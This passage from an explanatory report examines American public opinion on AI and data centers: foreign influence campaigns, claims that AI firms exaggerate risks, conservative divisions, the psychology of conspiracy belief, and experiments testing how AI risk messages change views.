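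The timing also counts against these posts as an explanation for the rise in opposition. The posts appeared before Annenberg's first survey began in mid-February, and the large rise came later. Linvill searched for only one hashtag, so he could have missed other posts. But OpenAI also found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. This finding is fairly credible because OpenAI needs data centers and would benefit if people thought the opposition was foreign.

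Other foreign activity was larger but mostly open. Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, found Russian, Chinese and Iranian outlets and accounts spreading criticism of American data centers. Richards does not dispute the individual findings, but points out that most of the material repeated accurate American journalism, often for audiences outside the United States. Alethea warned of "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition" if this continued. Asked about the effect so far, the company said it had not tried to measure impact and that suggesting otherwise "would be dishonest".

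China may well welcome delays to American data centers, but that would not show that it caused them. Evidence of a conspiracy would include payments or instructions from Chinese officials to the organizers of local protests. To show that foreign posts changed opinion, a researcher would have to find that opposition grew faster among people who saw them than among similar people who did not. The House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI in June to brief its members on foreign campaigns, so investigators may yet find more.

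### Do AI companies invent doom?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains influence over the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. Other critics think the companies' warnings about AI are advertising, since a product that might destroy the world must be powerful. In Politico's September poll, 26% of respondents thought the warnings were marketing.

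Both motives are plausible. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a start-up, so they sometimes welcome regulation. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, and competitors complained that it would protect the company's lead. In 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the Senate that the government license the most powerful AI models. In 2019 OpenAI attracted wide attention by withholding its full GPT-2 model as potentially dangerous, then released it nine months later.

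A company that profits from a warning may still believe it. People with no product to sell, such as Alan Turing and Jacob Coxon, have given similar warnings, and the attack on Hugging Face was not good publicity for OpenAI. The record on regulation is also mixed. Anthropic supported California's 2025 law on advanced AI, whose strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company trying to crush start-ups would probably not support that rule, although it might hope to look more responsible than its large competitors.

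Trump also calls the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, but his argument conflicts with Sacks's. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If strict rules would bankrupt the companies, they have no commercial reason to invent a danger that leads to them. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, supports Trump on this and considers the risks overblown. Huang sells the chips that fill data centers, so there are financial interests on both sides.

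Internal messages could settle whether AI executives believe their own warnings of extinction. Tobacco companies' files eventually showed that executives had privately accepted dangers they denied in public. The claim that AI executives are insincere would need the opposite evidence, such as emails in which those who warn of extinction tell one another that the risk is negligible. Lobbying records might also help if they showed companies asking for rules that burdened only their smaller competitors.

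### Carlson, Fox News and the dispute among conservatives

Data centers have divided people who usually support Trump. On October 30, days before the midterm elections, Tucker Carlson attacked data centers on his show. *Tucker Carlson Goes on Wild Rant Against Data Centers* (Kaloi, 2026) quotes him at length. He compared a data center to a prison whose inmates have to pay for its construction. He said the money goes to "the billionaire class", while everyone else loses their jobs and "human autonomy" and gets at best a government check. He then asked, "How about I overthrow the government now?"

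Carlson thinks nothing is hidden, so his account is not a conspiracy theory in the usual sense. He said sarcastically that he loves "how undisguised the whole project is" with data centers. His explanation was that powerful AI, together with enough Flock cameras, would make the public's consent unnecessary. This resembles the researchers' idea of gradual disempowerment, but Carlson treats it as the builders' openly stated intention. He offered no evidence that they had promised to put people out of work or ignore their wishes.

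A month earlier, as data centers became an issue in the midterms, several hosts at Fox News, Carlson's former network, had tried to calm their viewers' anger over AI. *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI* (Tesfaye, 2026) names Greg Gutfeld, Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Will Cain among them. These hosts were closer to Trump's position, while Carlson was closer to the many Republican voters who opposed a data center in their area.

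Other conservatives looked for a middle position. Steve Deace, a Blaze Media host, wants to pause construction but also said that "we need data". In Blaze Media's *Why America must PAUSE AI data centers before it's too late* (2026), he traces people's suspicion to the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials demanded immediate sacrifices and, in his view, lied about the reasons. He expects people to distrust any new crisis "that no one knew about 10 minutes ago". DeWeese and Meder oppose Trump's policy but don't blame Trump, who they believe is under pressure from AI promoters in his administration.

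### Local complaints, surveillance and religion

DeWeese and Meder begin with a verse from Proverbs about the danger of keeping company with fools. They then complain of rising electric bills, falling water supplies and confidentiality agreements between developers and local governments, before turning to the NSA and Palantir. A resident worried about electric bills could therefore also come away with an explanation of who is behind them. *AI & Data Centers* (DeWeese, 2026) also covers digital ID, digital currency and facial recognition, all of which prophecy writers connect with the mark of the beast. The proposed remedy is still ordinary politics, and in *Recent interviews on Reality Check Radio and ZIPPS media*, DeWeese (2026) urges people to organize locally and watch their councils closely.

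Privacy is a useful subject for such a coalition because the parties differ little on it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expected AI to harm privacy. The gap was wider on the environment, where 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected harm. A liberal worried about water and a conservative worried about the government can oppose the same data center, and both can object to an agreement that keeps the project's details secret. Officials of both parties have backed temporary bans on new centers.

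Religion seems to matter less in these disputes. Some conservative writers commonly open articles with a Bible verse, and JD Vance's remark about dark spiritual energy concerned AI companies, not data centers. Annenberg did not ask people why they opposed a center or break down its results by religion, so its survey cannot show how many had religious reasons or how many feared surveillance more than a higher bill.

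### Why hidden plans are persuasive

In a 2017 review, the psychologists Karen Douglas, Robbie Sutton and Aleksandra Cichocka grouped the motives for believing conspiracy theories into three wishes: to understand events, to feel safe and in control, and to think well of oneself and one's group. A secret agreement about a data center could appeal to all three. Residents cannot find out how much water it will use, they feel that others have made the decision for them, and a story about powerful outsiders lets them see themselves as defenders of their town. But Douglas and her colleagues found little evidence that believing in a conspiracy satisfies these needs, and some experiments suggest that it leaves people feeling more powerless.

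The evidence that feeling a lack of control makes people believe in conspiracies is weaker than popular accounts suggest. In a 2008 study, Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky found that participants made to feel they lacked control were more likely to see conspiracies in ambiguous stories. When Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt combined the results of many such experiments in 2020, they found no reliable overall effect. Feeling powerless may still contribute to conspiracy beliefs about data centers, but psychologists have not firmly established that it causes them.

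Political power may also matter. The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Joseph Parent examined more than 100,000 letters to newspapers from 1890 to 2010 and found that conspiracy accusations tended to target whichever party held the presidency. They concluded that conspiracy theories appeal especially to people who are losing. This conclusion fits residents who cannot stop a project their council has approved. It fits Trump less well, since he alleged a conspiracy while in office, although he was losing public support on this issue.

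In at least one study, *Attitudes towards AI* (2024), Jan-Philipp Stein and colleagues used questionnaires to measure 298 people's views of AI and their "conspiracy mentality", a general tendency to suspect secret plots. People with more of this tendency viewed AI more negatively. This is a correlation from a small sample and concerns attitudes to AI in general, so it does not show who believes that data centers are for spying, that China is behind the protests or that companies make up warnings of doom. It also cannot show that a particular critic of AI is wrong, since a suspicious person may be right about a secret water contract.

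Researchers have also used AI to argue against conspiracy theories. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and many then discussed the evidence for it with a chatbot. Those who did became about 20% less confident in the theory on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The method might work less well on people who think AI was designed to watch them, because they would first have to tell the chatbot what they believe.

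## Experiments on how AI risk messages change opinion

An experiment can show how a message affects the people who receive it, as one did with the chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories. The experimenter randomly chooses who reads a warning, which creates a comparable group who don't read it. The polls of September 2026 could not show the effect of the warnings, because the warnings had reached so many people that pollsters had no such group.

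### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If talk of doomsday is a distraction, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

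Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with its opening text. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

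Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so the second study asked about likelihood and impact separately. The third used all three measures. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating.

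| Rating | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
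| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without the adjustment, about three or four hypotheses would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all 69 were false.

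The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the increase of 0.28 was modest, equivalent to 28 readers in 100 moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest did not move. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should fall. Only one of the seven changes in those ratings was negative. It narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not repeat it.

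Regardless of what they had read, participants in the third study thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though extinction would presumably be far worse than biased hiring software. Some participants may have rated any serious harm near the top of the scale.

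The experiments have several limits. The control group read nothing, so part of any effect could come from reading anything about AI. Participants answered soon after seeing five headlines, which is very different from following the news for months. The studies also predate the incidents of 2026.

A more basic problem is that people can rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a legislative committee with time for one hearing on AI has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, but based their conclusion on the separate ratings. Their results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers indifferent to present harms, but little evidence of how editors, legislators and charities divide their time and money.

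In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and calls the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones untrue. It also objects to Hoes calling existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. That phrase makes the result slightly more credible, since it suggests that she did not want to defend people who warn of extinction.

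### A talk at Harvard

A live speaker might change more minds than a headline. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

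In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

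The rise in the median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median rose 20 percentage points by moving up one range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 people raised their estimate and six lowered it.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
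|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who said they had known little about the subject changed their opinions most. That is plausible, because someone who has already heard an argument has less reason to change their mind on hearing it again. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when people the talk had just persuaded might have felt that they had known very little. The fall among experts comes from two people.

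The audience had also chosen to come. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The Harvard question assumed unimpeded development and was asked more than two years later, which may explain part of the gap, but people who attend an evening talk with that title are probably unusually worried or curious. The talk might have no effect on people who would never attend it, or might annoy them.

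The study had no control group, so the talk's arguments are only one possible cause of the change. People may have felt that a higher number was expected of them, though the survey was anonymous. Some may have reconsidered because they had to answer the question twice. Kestin and Soares could have addressed some of these problems by inviting a random half of the people who registered to a different talk and giving everyone both surveys. Soares also had an interest in the result because he gave the talk and co-wrote the book, so a repeat by people with no stake in it would be more informative than a larger audience.

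### What readers take from a text

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. They randomly assigned American readers to seven or eight pages of articles about either chatbot models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favored no difference between the wordings on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

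Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet, which included a comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. The question about society was the same both times, but the questions about safety testing were different, which could explain some of the drop in confidence. The evidence on whether the packet increased fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

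Hou and colleagues found little sign that a single reading of phrases such as "AI wants" prepares people to see a mind, or even a spirit, in the machine, though years of such language could still have an effect. The substance of a text seems to matter more than its wording. The experiment does not show that a sermon saying a demon speaks through a chatbot would be harmless, because such a sermon makes a claim about the world.

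Field ran a similar experiment on AI experts, randomly assigning each to read one of four texts: a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a passage by the technologist Bill Joy, a vivid near-term scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. This would fit the Harvard pattern, in which well-informed people changed their views least. However, only 87 experts continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and a sample that small would detect only large effects.

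### The messages people say would move them

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 AI risk messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Participants saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show which messages, if any, would change anyone's opinion. The ranking is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because a headline about extinction can make the danger seem more real without making a person sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues also did not include privacy or surveillance among their themes, although Americans are most pessimistic about AI's effects on privacy.

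A British trial had a similar result. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and measured their willingness to act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of any harm in the trial.

Other campaigners hope to combine the messages rather than choose between them. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned dials to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centers and privacy, moving on to the attack on Hugging Face, and only then raising future catastrophes. The sequence may work well, but focus groups are small, and people can like a message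 as it plays without changing their minds.

### Combined frames and attitudes that go together

People outside campaigns also combine accounts of AI. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed more than 370,000 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets, and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. They describe people as "laminating", or layering, frames. An interviewee from India, whom they call Deepak, combined corporate power, foreign domination and influence over people's minds. He compared AI companies to the British traders who bought cheap Indian cotton and sold it back as cloth, and he thought today's companies could manipulate people as well as economies.

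This layering helps explain why a complaint about a data center's water use can lead to talk of surveillance and digital currency. Anthis and colleagues suggest that concern about one risk need not reduce concern about others and may increase it. They also warn that a message may have the opposite effect once people simplify it. For example, "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict rules" can become "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. These are interpretations of what people said and wrote, and the researchers do not claim to have measured cause and effect. Their published list of frames includes surveillance and existential risk but nothing plainly religious, perhaps because they studied newspapers, verified Twitter accounts and AI professionals rather than sermons.

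Surveys can show which attitudes occur together. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of attitudes to European Union rules, found that people who feared uncontrollable AI tended to be more worried about misinformation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine how trust and perceived risk relate to support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems.

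Perceived risk had the strongest link to support for a slowdown and bans. Among people with the same demographic characteristics and levels of trust, those who rated AI's risks 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale were, on average, about 0.8 points more supportive of a slowdown and about one point more supportive of bans.

Bullock and colleagues found that people with more trust in government were less likely to support a slowdown. But these people also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself. Once the researchers took those other kinds of trust into account, people with more trust in government were more likely to support a slowdown. Much of the link between distrust of government and support for regulation therefore seems to come from distrust of the companies.

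None of this establishes that fear causes support for regulation. Someone who already wants a ban may describe AI as dangerous to justify the ban, and someone who has lost work to AI may both fear it and want it regulated because of that loss. Bullock and colleagues say they could not test causation with their data.

### An experiment on religious and surveillance messages

Researchers have apparently not yet compared religious, demonic and surveillance messages about AI in an experiment, or tested whether a pastor is a more credible messenger than an engineer. License plate cameras would be a good subject for such an experiment because the facts about them are well documented.

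Every participant would read that the cameras record each passing car, that police can search the records without a warrant, and that some alerts are wrong. A control group would read nothing more, and everyone else would also read one of three endings, chosen at random. In the technical ending, the problem would be error rates and access controls. In the surveillance ending, it would be that officials can follow a citizen's movements. In the religious ending, it would be that people are claiming a knowledge of one another that belongs to God.

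A message about demons or the Antichrist would not fit this design, because it adds a factual claim. Researchers could test one separately, but they could not tell whether any effect came from the religious language or from the extra claim.

Researchers could also vary the messenger by attributing each text at random to an engineer, a civil liberties lawyer or a pastor. In climate research, Nan Li and colleagues found in 2016 that conservatives who had heard of Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment were less concerned about climate change than those who had not, though this was only a correlation. In a 2017 experiment by Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues, Americans who saw a photograph of Francis became more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue. Pope Leo's encyclical on AI could likewise persuade some people and put off others.

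The experiment should measure comprehension, concern and support for particular policies, such as requiring a warrant or deleting records after seven days. Comprehension matters because a text could raise concern but leave readers falsely believing that the cameras follow every car continuously. Asking again a month later would show whether any change lasted.

Researchers would need about 300 readers per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 points on a five-point scale, if answers have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. That difference is roughly the effect that Hoes and Gilardi found. To have the same chance of detecting whether a message works differently on people who expect the end times, they would need about 1,200 readers per message, or nearly 5,000 in all. This assumes that half the sample holds that belief and that the message's effect differs by 0.25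 points between the two groups.

Data from those extra participants would help explain why, in Matthew Billet's survey, people who thought divine forces controlled the end of the world were less likely to support preventive measures. If the religious ending raised these believers' concern but lowered their support for a warrant requirement, the religious framing would be at least part of the reason. If their support held steady or rose, a more likely explanation would be something else they have in common, such as distrust of government.
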